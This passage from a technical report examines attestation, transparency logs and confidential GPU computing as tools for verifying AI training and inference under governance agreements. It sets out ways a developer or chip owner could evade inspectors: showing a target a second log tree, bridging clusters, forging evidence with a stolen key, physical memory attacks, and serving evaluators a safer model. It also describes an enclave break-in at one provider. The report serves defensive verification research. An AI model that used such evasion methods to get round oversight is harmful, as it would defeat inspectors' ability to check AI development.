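4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. It sends nothing to a server running unlogged software.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also creates a new disk encryption key at every restart and discards the old one, so any data left on the disk becomes unreadable.

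Step 2 covers code that loads after boot, which the launch measurement of an ordinary confidential virtual machine usually leaves out. Apple also removed remote login from the servers, so administrators can't use it to change the software or look at requests, even during an outage.

The log stops Apple from secretly running different software for one person, but an attacker who had broken into a single server might still try to direct that person's requests to it. Apple therefore hides who is making each request, an approach it calls "target diffusion". Each request passes through another company's relay, which hides the device's IP address, and carries a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying the user. The load balancer can't tell users apart, so it can't send a chosen user to a chosen server.

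### How a hash tree exposes a changed or hidden entry

Transparency logs usually store their entries in a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. For a log of four software releases, the calculation runs:

a = H(release 1), b = H(release 2), c = H(release 3), d = H(release 4)
p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)
root = H(p, q)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator only has to supply d and p. The device hashes release 3 to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with the signed root. A proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, so a phone can check it quickly.

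Suppose the operator then adds releases 5 and 6:

r = H(H(release 5), H(release 6))
new root = H(old root, r)

Anyone who saved the old root can ask for r and repeat this calculation. If the operator had replaced release 2, b would be different, and so would p and the old root. To hide the change, the operator would have to find a false r that still gave the new root, which would require breaking the hash function.

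Hiding an entry is harder to detect. A user's device refuses any release that isn't in the log, and researchers would see a secret release if the operator added it to the public log. To run a secret release for one user, the operator could instead build a second tree that contains it and show that tree only to that user. The user's device would receive a valid proof because the second tree is valid on its own.

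This trick fails if anyone compares the target's root with the public one. Two different roots signed by the operator for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Some logs make this comparison routine by using witnesses, outside organisations that sign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If devices require the witnesses' signatures, the operator can't show anyone a second tree without the witnesses' help.

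Web browsers already depend on similar logs, called Certificate Transparency logs, which record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Apple's rules for these logs forbid an operator from showing conflicting versions of a log to different parties. Apple runs the Private Cloud Compute log itself but gives researchers a tool to check its consistency.

A correctly run log can still contain a harmful release. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log's operator from checks on whether the entries are safe, and warns that people often do only some of the checks and believe they have finished. The log keeps a permanent, visible record of a backdoored release, but someone still has to find the backdoor.

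### What researchers can and can't examine

Apple publishes the executable files of every production release, including the unencrypted bootloader and security processor firmware. In October 2024 it released a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to download each release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

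Apple has released the source code for only some components, under a restrictive licence. These include the code that creates and checks attestations, and the program on the user's device that enforces the log. For the rest, researchers have to examine the executable files, which is slower, and they can't rebuild the software from source to check that it matches.

Apple discloses less about the models than about the software. The servers protect the model files from tampering just as they protect the code, but Apple's commitment to publish measurements refers to code, and the research environment uses demonstration models. A user can therefore be fairly confident about how the server treats a prompt, but can't examine the model that answers it. This is reasonable for a privacy service, but an inspector would usually care most about the model.

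Outsiders also have no guarantee that they can read a release before Apple uses it. A server can run a new image as soon as the image's measurement is in the log, but Apple may take up to 90 days after that to publish the image. If researchers later found a backdoor, the log would prove that Apple had approved the release, which gives Apple a strong reason not to include one. But the log would not have protected users whose requests that release had already handled.

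### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the service beyond its own hardware and data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud for the most demanding requests, which uses Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, Intel CPUs with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models. This is the commercial technology that most of the governance pilots used, but with several additional safeguards:

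- A second append-only record lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service, so nobody can quietly add a machine.
- For components that could leak user data if someone compromised them, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One vendor's leaked key would therefore not be enough to forge it.
- Apple treats the host's software as part of the system that outsiders must be able to inspect, while ordinary confidential computing tries to make the host irrelevant. Google says the two companies developed an open-source version of this software together.
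- The keys that decrypt requests stay in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

The first three would also be useful in governance, where the inspector has to worry about hidden machines, forged signatures and a host that belongs to the chip owner. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices reject any software it hasn't approved.

Apple said the new version would gain its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so the earliest deployments lacked some of them. It promised to publish the executable files, give selected researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in 2026.

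### Similar systems and the missing interface

Google and Meta have built similar services. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and uses attestation, a transparency log and a relay that hides internet addresses. Google hired the security company NCC Group (2025) to examine it. NCC Group spent 21 person-days on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography and attestation, and 44 on other components, including the relay and the log. The review was substantial, but the public has to rely on NCC Group's conclusions. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open alternative for ordinary cloud hardware and describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

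Meta's Private Processing provides AI features for WhatsApp messages and aims to keep those messages hidden from Meta and WhatsApp, as end-to-end encryption does. According to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site for engineers, Meta promised to give researchers the image of its confidential virtual machine and to record the image's hash in a log run by a third party. The third-party log makes Meta's design stronger than Apple's in this respect, because an intruder who took over Meta's servers would still not control the log.

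These services protect features inside the companies' own products. Businesses and developers usually reach models through an API, and Ansari found in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock did not offer attested inference through theirs, based on documentation as of 22 May. Google and Amazon sold enclaves to cloud customers but had not connected them to their model APIs. Ansari concluded that product decisions were the obstacle and that a regulator could expect companies to comply within two to three years.

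This has since begun to change. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented a service called Private Inference on 29 September and started testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that Ansari's survey did not cover, announced confidential inference in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to release its full serving software as open source so that auditors can check it. Anthropic has published a research design in which a small trusted program decrypts data and passes it to the AI chip, partly because some AI chips do not fully support confidential computing.

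Most customers of the largest developers still can't check which model answered them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges this and explores a different solution. The developer would commit to a model and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that doesn't depend on a chipmaker's keys.

Some smaller companies already log their models. Tinfoil (2025) gives customers a program that compares the server code and model weights with entries in Sigstore, a public log for software. Its approach relies on open weights, which anyone can download and test. A company with secret weights could log the weights' hash in the same way, but outsiders couldn't examine the weights themselves.

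### What a log for AI governance would need

An entry in a governance log would have to identify an approved combination of model, server software and policy, with the hash of each and the signatures of everyone who approved it. Because nobody can delete an entry, the log would also need expiry dates and a way to record withdrawn approvals. Developers might object that a public list of hashes reveals how many models they have and when each was ready. They could instead combine each model's hash with a secret random number, log a hash of the result, and reveal the number only to inspectors.

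Somebody also has to refuse anything that is not in the log. *RFC 9162*, the specification for Certificate Transparency, explains that once browsers reject unlogged certificates, the companies issuing them have to log them all. In Private Cloud Compute, the user's device refuses servers running unlogged software. A regulator could require the same of apps that connect to public AI services. But if a company or a state uses a model only internally, no outsider's device receives the answers, and an unlogged model may go unnoticed. Key release could enforce the log in that case only if someone else supplied the model.

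#### Who would run it

If the chip owner ran the log alone, it could show an inspector one tree and its own engineers another. In a treaty between two states, each could run a witness, and a tree's root would be valid only if both witnesses had signed it. Neither state could then create a second valid tree without the other's help. However, either could block new entries by refusing to sign, so the treaty would need a deadline for signing and a procedure for disputes.

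#### Who would watch it

Reviewers can miss flaws even when code is public. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on NEAR AI, a company that runs models in enclaves and publishes its configuration. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside one of its enclaves. Volunteers from teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July and noted in August that some control functions had no password. But they missed the two flaws that let an outsider reach one of those functions and run code through it.

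In a second case, four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed a weakness in the encryption offered by Venice, another provider. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, a 2025 audit of a shared component.

Under a treaty, each side would need paid specialists rather than volunteers, and they would have to finish reading and testing the code before the software was used. Apple's 90-day allowance would be too long, since a forbidden training run or evaluation could be over before inspectors saw the program.

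#### Anonymous inspectors

Target diffusion could also make it harder for a developer to give evaluators a safer model than the public gets, a risk the Gemini pilots did not rule out. If evaluators sent some of their prompts through an anonymous relay, mixed in with ordinary requests, the developer would struggle to treat them differently. The prompts would still need to resemble normal use, because an obvious test question would identify the sender as an evaluator. This would work for public services, but not for models without outside users.

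### Why Apple's position differs from a treaty

Apple can make the system work because it controls most of it.

| Task | Private Cloud Compute | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Apple, plus Nvidia, Intel and Google for the version on Google Cloud | A chipmaker that one side may distrust |
| Holding the servers | Apple or Google | The chip owner under inspection |
| Approving the software | Apple | Both sides |
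| Running the log | Apple | Neither side alone |
| Refusing unlogged software | The user's device, running Apple's software | The inspecting party, if it has a connection to refuse |

The log limits what Apple can do on its servers without leaving evidence, but users still have to trust Apple in other ways. For example, Apple writes the program on the phone that checks the log, and could release an update that removed the check. Researchers might notice, since they can inspect the phone's software too. Most iPhone owners accept this risk because they already trust Apple with the rest of the phone. A state would have no reason to trust a rival's checking program and would have to write its own.

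Apple plans for skilled attackers with physical access to a server, but assumes they are intruders. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server with a tamper switch, and checks it again on arrival at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple's *SOC 3* assurance report (2026) covers the controls over this process for the year to April 2026. Under a treaty, the chip owner could be the attacker, so the inspecting party would need its own people at each of these stages.

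Apple's defence also relies on target diffusion, which limits a compromised server to a small share of requests, from users the attacker can't choose. This limits the damage to privacy but does little to prevent false evidence. A chip owner can choose which server produces its reports, and one server with a stolen signing key could certify false records for every workload assigned to it. The inspecting party could reduce this risk by choosing at random which servers must produce the evidence, but it would first need a complete list of the chip owner's machines.

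## Can attestation extend from one GPU to a frontier training cluster?

None of the governance demonstrations described so far used more than one GPU. Developers train frontier models on far more, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives over 100,000 H100s as an example. Public tests show confidential mode working across eight GPUs in one server, and Nvidia has announced it for racks of 72. Joining many servers or racks into one attested cluster is harder, and there appears to be no public demonstration of it.

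### How a training run uses many GPUs

A frontier model is too large for one GPU's memory, and training it on one GPU would take centuries, so developers divide the work among many GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results after each layer. In data parallelism, several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and process different training examples. After each step, the groups average their gradients, the adjustments each group calculated for the weights.

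Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections, so it usually runs over NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs in the same server or rack. Chips called NVSwitches route the NVLink traffic. Averaging gradients between groups of GPUs usually involves a slower data-centre network between servers or racks.

Single-GPU confidential mode protects the GPU, the virtual machine and the link between them. In a cluster, much of the traffic leaves that boundary. A chip owner could read the weights from an unprotected link. The owner could also alter the gradients sent between servers. The finished model would then no longer be the product of the approved code and data, even though every chip had passed attestation.

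The inspecting party also needs to know which machines took part. An unattested server could join the run and contribute gradients computed from forbidden data. A developer could report only some of its servers and so understate the computation it used.

### What Nvidia supports in each generation

On Hopper, ordinary confidential mode assigns one GPU to a virtual machine. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode for larger jobs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it as available only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, all assigned to one confidential virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between GPUs. According to Nvidia, attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

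A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise the unencrypted data. It adds that attackers may find it hard to obtain an instrument that can decode NVLink traffic, because NVLink is proprietary. That difficulty might stop an intruder in a cloud data centre, but an inspecting party could not rule out that a state could build such an instrument.

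Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes a mode that protects up to eight of them, but the software arrived later. Nvidia's release notes for its 580 driver list support for Blackwell only with a single GPU. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink disappeared from a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and someone replied that an upcoming release would support it. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. By July 2026, Nvidia listed the mode as supported on both the HGX B200 and the HGX B300.

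Newer systems use NVLink to connect 72 GPUs in a single rack. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Nvidia extended confidential computing to one of these systems, Grace Blackwell NVL72, on 21 October, and that Google Cloud was adding support on its A4X Max machines. The article does not say whether all 72 GPUs can form a single protected group.

Nvidia promises confidential computing across a whole rack for its next generation of GPUs, Rubin. In January 2026, VentureBeat described the newly announced Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale confidential platform. Nvidia calls it a "unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Sina lists eight-GPU Rubin servers among the systems newly supported in October, but not Vera Rubin NVL72, so it is unclear whether customers could already use the rack-scale version.

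| System | GPUs in one protected group | NVLink traffic | Status | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX H100 and H200 | 8 | Unencrypted | Available | No multi-GPU test known |
| HGX B200 and B300 | 8 | Encrypted | Available | Speed of the B200, but not its security |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Not stated | Not stated | Support announced October 2026 | None known |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Announced January 2026 | None known |

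In October Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer rent whole servers from a cloud company and manage all the software on them. Nvidia says developers "operate and verify the environment themselves" and don't have to trust the cloud company. This may suit large training jobs. But a regulator would be checking the developer, so the regulator would have to verify the attestation itself and approve the software.

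### Two sources that disagree

Sources from 2026 conflict on whether confidential computing works with multiple GPUs. Ansari's April taxonomy of governance mechanisms states that current GPU implementations "do not yet support multi-GPU workloads". Intel's June documentation lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the B200.

Intel is right about the products. Nvidia's white paper described eight-GPU modes eight months before Ansari repeated the claim, which came from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues. That paper also reported that Nvidia had suggested it would add multi-GPU support in its next generation.

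That detail does not affect Ansari's broader conclusion that enclaves suit small, well-defined checks better than whole frontier training runs. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request and returns a single pass or fail for the group, plus the details of each GPU. Its sample result has no entry for the NVSwitches and does not record whether the GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic. Eight Hopper GPUs could all pass while exchanging unencrypted data, so a verifier would have to check the hardware model and the mode as well as the overall result.

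### How much slower several GPUs run

Asad and Grunseid also ran the most detailed public tests of several GPUs in confidential mode, on a server with eight B200s.

| Test | GPUs | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining results across GPUs (all-reduce) | 4 | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| Exchanging data between all GPUs (all-to-all) | 4 | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
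| Small write from one GPU to another | 4 | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times as long |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 2,458 tokens/s | 2,420 tokens/s | 1.5% slower |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% slower |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% longer |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | 8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% longer |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% longer |

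A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. MiniMax-M2.7 is another, with 229 billion parameters.

Asad and Grunseid report a bandwidth loss of about 10% in the first two tests, but their figures give 16% and 13%. Their headline range of 10–13% for training also leaves out the 8-bit result. They recommend 16-bit training in confidential mode, though 16-bit training was faster for this model even without encryption.

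The added time in training came from communication between GPUs, while arithmetic ran at its usual speed. The same was largely true of serving. The GPUs exchange much more data while reading a prompt than while producing each word of the reply, so the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14% when replies were short. The extra time to send each command also grew, from 12 microseconds on one GPU to about 31 microseconds in total on a server with eight.

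A developer could accept losses of this size in an eight-GPU server, though the tests measured only speed.

### The network between servers

Training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode blocks it. Asad and Grunseid explain that data has to go instead from the sending GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the receiving GPU.

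The data passes through the encrypted bounce buffers described earlier at both ends, at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. Adding CPU threads does not increase this speed, because the current software uses one CPU core per GPU for this encryption. The network card is outside the enclave, so the virtual machine must also encrypt the data before sending it to the other server.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. In the test with the 41-billion-parameter model, each of the eight GPUs holds about 5 billion weights. At two bytes each, the gradients for those weights take up about 10 gigabytes. A common method of averaging gradients across many servers has each GPU send and receive about twice that amount:

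time per exchange ≈ 2 × 10 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 2 seconds

This would lengthen a 15.8-second training step by 13%, or by less if the GPUs kept calculating during the exchange. The mixture-of-experts model has about as many gradients to exchange, but each of its steps takes only 2.4 seconds, so the exchange could nearly double the length of a step. Both figures assume that a GPU can send and receive at full speed at the same time, which the current software may not allow.

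The trusted I/O design described earlier could remove the detour if the CPU, GPU, network card and any switches all supported it, but the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not use it. Nvidia is also developing confidential computing across several servers, which these benchmarks do not cover.

### Establishing which machines belong to the cluster

No single component of a cluster provides a trustworthy view of the whole. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's CPU can detect only its own connections, and that network cards and switches can detect only their neighbours. Management software can show the whole layout, but the chip owner controls that software and might alter its output.

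O'Gara and colleagues describe two possible designs. In a fixed set, chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the set. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that contacts it, and refuses connections beyond a limit that only a regulator can change. A fixed set is difficult to repair because someone has to authorise the replacement chip without giving the owner a way to add extra ones.

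Key release could approximate the second design with existing enclaves. One enclave would act as coordinator, check every server's attestation, and give the cluster's network key only to servers that passed. The servers would ignore any traffic not encrypted with that key. The coordinator's list of recipients would serve as the membership list. Each GPU's attestation result also contains a unique device number, so a verifier could notice if the owner had counted one GPU in two servers.

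This arrangement fails if even a few devices are compromised. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could use them as a bridge between two supposedly separate clusters. The bridge would only have to carry the averaged gradients. Each cluster could then report a size below the legal limit while both trained the same model.

Slow outside connections may not prevent this either. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

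### A worked example with 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers:

100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 servers

Each server produces one combined report covering its CPUs and its eight GPUs. Schambach and colleagues took 1.16 seconds to attest a server with one GPU, and attesting eight would take somewhat longer. At 1.16 seconds each, 12,500 servers would take about four hours to attest one after another, but they could all attest at the same time.

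The company can summarise the reports in a hash tree like the one in Apple's log. The tree needs 14 levels, because 13 would cover only 2¹³ = 8,192 reports and 14 cover up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The company gives the inspecting party the single hash at the top. To prove later that a certain report was in the tree, it supplies that report and 14 other hashes totalling less than a kilobyte.

The inspecting party then chooses servers at random. It must receive the top hash before it announces its choice, or the company could prepare good reports for just those servers. If a share p of the servers is misconfigured and the inspector checks n of them, then:

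chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. The calculation assumes that a check always detects a misconfigured server and that the company cannot fix the server before the inspector checks it.

Sampling works much less well when fewer servers are wrong. The table assumes that the inspector never picks the same server twice.

| Misconfigured servers | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
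|---|---|---|
| 1,250 (10%) | Over 99.9% | About 30 |
| 125 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 22% | About 3,200 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 11,875 |

A sample of 300 is therefore good at finding careless configuration, but it would probably miss a single server acting as a bridge between clusters.

The inspecting party has little reason to sample the attestation reports themselves, because a computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second and so can verify all 12,500 reports. Random selection is more useful for checks that take more work, such as sending someone to confirm that a server is in the declared building, or recalculating part of the training. Neither kind of check would find chips that the company had left off the list.

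### From a list of machines to a record of training

The tree shows which machines were in an approved state at one moment, but a claim about training has to cover months, during which the cluster changes constantly. If each server needed one repair a year, for example, technicians would work on about 34 of the 12,500 servers every day.

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other information it needs to continue, so that it can restart from the latest one after a failure. Every restart is a risk for an inspecting party, because the company could instead load a checkpoint that it had trained elsewhere on forbidden data.

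A chain of records could prevent this. Each time the software saved a checkpoint, the coordinator would sign a new record:

recordₙ = H(recordₙ₋₁, members, checkpoint, data, operations)

Here "members" is the top hash of the current tree of servers, "checkpoint" is the hash of the saved weights, "data" is a hash of the training examples used since the last record, and "operations" is the amount of computation so far. If a server failed on day 40, its replacement would have to pass attestation before receiving the network key. The software would then hash the checkpoint it was about to load and continue only if the hash matched the one in the latest record. The next record would contain the top hash of a new tree that included the replacement.

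The company might also copy the day-40 checkpoint and train two versions from it, showing the inspecting party only one. A public log of the records would help, because the software could refuse any checkpoint other than the latest in the log. The checkpoints would also have to stay encrypted, with keys available only to attested servers, or the company could train the second version on machines outside the cluster.

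#### Training data

O'Gara and colleagues list verifying data in distributed training as an open problem, partly because only some of the GPUs handle the training examples. For example, when developers split a model's layers into sequential stages, the GPUs in later stages receive only the results of earlier calculations.

PAL\*M's dataset hash does not depend on the order of the records, so it could solve part of this problem. Each server that reads data could multiply the hashes of its records, and the coordinator could multiply the servers' products to get a hash for the whole cluster. PAL\*M's tests used only one GPU, so nobody has shown that this works for trillions of tokens.

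#### Total computation

Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, so the coordinator would need another way to estimate the number of operations. For an ordinary language model in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Attested software could report the model size and token count, and the inspecting party could compare the resulting operation count with the most that the listed GPUs could have performed during the run. A large gap would need an explanation, such as slow communication or a second, unreported job.

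A secure meter on the chip would be more direct, but none exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would then take about four more years for enough chips to contain it.

#### Checking the record by repeating part of it

A verifier that did not fully trust the enclaves could rerun part of the training. Ansari describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks a segment, trains from the earlier checkpoint on the same data, and checks whether it reaches the later one.

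The two results will rarely be identical because small differences in the order of calculations change the weights. The verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to accept. It would also need its own GPUs, access to the weights and data, or a cluster that both sides trust. Ansari says these methods still need research.

### The largest training run in public sources

Most work on confidential computing for AI concerns running trained models. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a tested design for deploying inference workloads in corporate data centres. Schambach and colleagues designed their system for training as well, but benchmarked only inference, on a single H200.

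The largest training workload in confidential mode with published results appears to be Asad and Grunseid's, which used eight B200s and models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters. They timed training steps to measure the slowdown from confidential mode but did not report an attested record of a completed run. The largest workload with signed evidence of what was trained appears to be PAL\*M's fine-tuning on a single H100. Companies may have done larger runs without publishing them.

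Each GPU in Asad and Grunseid's server performed about 550 trillion operations per second when training the 41-billion-parameter model in confidential mode. At that rate, the server's eight GPUs would take about 72 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take about two days if communication between servers didn't slow it down, but nobody has publicly measured that slowdown in confidential mode.

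## What was left untested against a hostile chip owner?

Nvidia, Intel and AMD publish threat models describing which attackers their products should resist. These cover an attacker who controls the server's software, but largely leave out one who can also open the server. A chip owner trying to deceive an inspector could control the software and open the server.

### What the chipmakers promise

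According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia aims for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to resist software attacks, attempts to restore old software or data, and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a listening device to the PCIe link or the server's memory. It does not aim to protect against "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service. In confidential mode, the GPU also disables a hardware debugging port and gives the server's remote-management processor only anonymous data about the card's health.

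Nvidia can't keep all of this promise alone, because the CPU encrypts the server's memory, and the CPU makers, Intel and AMD, promise less. Nvidia's deployment documentation is more cautious. It lists physical attack, without qualification, among the things confidential computing does not protect against, along with a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider. Nvidia also trusts the platform operator to launch the machine correctly. In a governance case, the chip owner may be both the model provider and the platform operator.

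Intel (2026) rates its memory protection separately for software and physical attackers:

| Protection | Software attacker | Physical attacker, standard mode | Physical attacker, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back in place | Yes | No | No |

The encryption keeps memory secret from someone who sees the encrypted contents once, but not from someone who can keep observing them.

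In a presentation on SEV-SNP, AMD's Brijesh Singh similarly lists "advanced physical attacks" on a running system among the things the technology does not protect against.

The companies also treat reports of software and physical flaws differently. AMD (2026) scored the severity of a firmware flaw that a malicious hypervisor could exploit, as it would for any other vulnerability. Intel (2025) declined to list physical attacks on its memory encryption in the public vulnerability catalogue because it had never claimed to stop them. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates for several families of server chips against a flaw that requires physical access to exploit, even though AMD considers the flaw outside its threat model.

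### Why a cloud customer can accept this

Cloud customers can deal with the physical risk through their choice of provider. The Hacker News (2025) reports advice to run servers in secure buildings and use cloud providers with independent physical security. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and its staff have little to gain from opening a server to read one hospital's records.

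Customers can also check that a report came from such a building. Intel notes that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A customer can therefore reject a report from a genuine Intel chip located elsewhere.

The same check does little for an inspector, since it only confirms that the machine belongs to the party under suspicion. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, academic researchers showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could obtain valid attestations for AI work running outside the protected environment. Intel and AMD responded that their threat models exclude attacks that require physical access, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the finding did not change the company's position.

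A report could therefore pass every signature and measurement check and still be false. A verifier normally deals with a known weakness by refusing old firmware, but that doesn't work if the chipmaker plans no fix. The remaining protection is whatever keeps the owner from tampering with the machine, and commercial attestation reports contain no evidence about that.

### The demonstrations and the powers of an owner

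A hostile owner would have five powers that matter here:

- Control of host software: the owner runs the hypervisor and can start altered programs, old firmware or a GPU outside confidential mode.
- Physical access: the owner can open the server and attach equipment to it.
- Long time: the owner may keep a chip for years. An attack has to succeed only once, and a method discovered later also works on chips already installed.
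- Control of supply and repair: the owner can swap parts and decide which machines an inspector sees. A GPU that leaves the cluster as "broken" still contains a working key.
- State resources: a government can pay for specialist laboratories and keep their work secret.

In the table below, "tested" means somebody tried to defeat the check using the listed power. "Assumed away" means the set-up relied on the chip or a trusted company to stop the owner from using that power. "Not addressed" means the published account describes no protection against an owner with that power.

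| Demonstration | Host software | Physical access | Long time | Supply and repair | State resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool, 2023 | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AICert, 2024 | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
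| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Gemini pilots, 2026 | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Tested in part | Assumed away | Not addressed | Assumed away | Not addressed |

Apple is rated "tested in part" because it pays outsiders for successful attacks on its server software. Its controls on server delivery are rated "assumed away" because Apple runs them itself. In the other five rows, a cloud company held the machines, so the experiments did not test most of what an owner could physically do to them.

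Gu and colleagues, working outside the governance projects, came closest to testing the GPU against a hostile host when they probed the H100's firewall. Their work gives some reason to expect that the GPU used in the Gemini pilots would resist a dishonest administrator, but it covered only one component.

The Gemini paper overstates the protection against physical access. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even if it physically inspected the memory. That is reasonable for a single look at the memory, but it does not hold for an attacker who can observe the memory repeatedly. Intel, which made the pilot's CPU, rates its own protection against physical attackers as partial.

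Testing the first column would take only an altered program or a GPU left in normal mode, while testing the next two would take a server, a laboratory and some months. The organisers could give both sets of tests to an independent group and ask it to produce a passing report for a model that nobody approved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for this kind of red teaming, meaning attacks by people hired to find weaknesses, and suggests using companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest run by the US standards agency.

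### How many keys an owner would need

Ansari argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and groups attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly look for weak firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could carry out some physical attacks with commercial equipment. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits.

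Even a state would struggle to do that to thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture to be the more serious threat from states.

This argument about scale applies better to built-in off-switches, which an owner has to defeat in every chip, than to signed evidence. The owner may need only one stolen key to forge evidence, because that key can sign any number of reports.

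The inspecting party can make forgery harder by rejecting reports that share a device number. Faking the state of 1,000 servers would then require about 1,000 keys. This does not help with a safety evaluation that runs on a single server, where one key is enough.

### Physical safeguards and how ready they are

| Safeguard | Readiness | Main weakness against an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection visits | Usable now | The owner has the machines between visits |
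| Sites that both sides guard | Possible in principle, not yet built for this purpose | Practical only for a small cluster |
| Sealed enclosures | Research and development | Every repair breaks the seal |
| Key revocation | In use now | Someone has to discover the theft |
| Redesigned memory protection | Partly available in new chips | Doesn't protect chips already installed |

Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, which is probably truer of counting machines than of finding a skilled alteration inside one. Ansari also cites Wasil and colleagues, who think data-centre inspections need some further research but no fundamentally new technology.

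Guarding a whole frontier cluster around the clock would be expensive and intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the two sides instead build a small cluster that both can physically secure. They could use it to rerun samples of the owner's declared work and compare the results. The owner's main cluster would then need less physical protection, because the evidence would no longer depend entirely on its chips. But the owner would have to allow the weights and data into the shared cluster.

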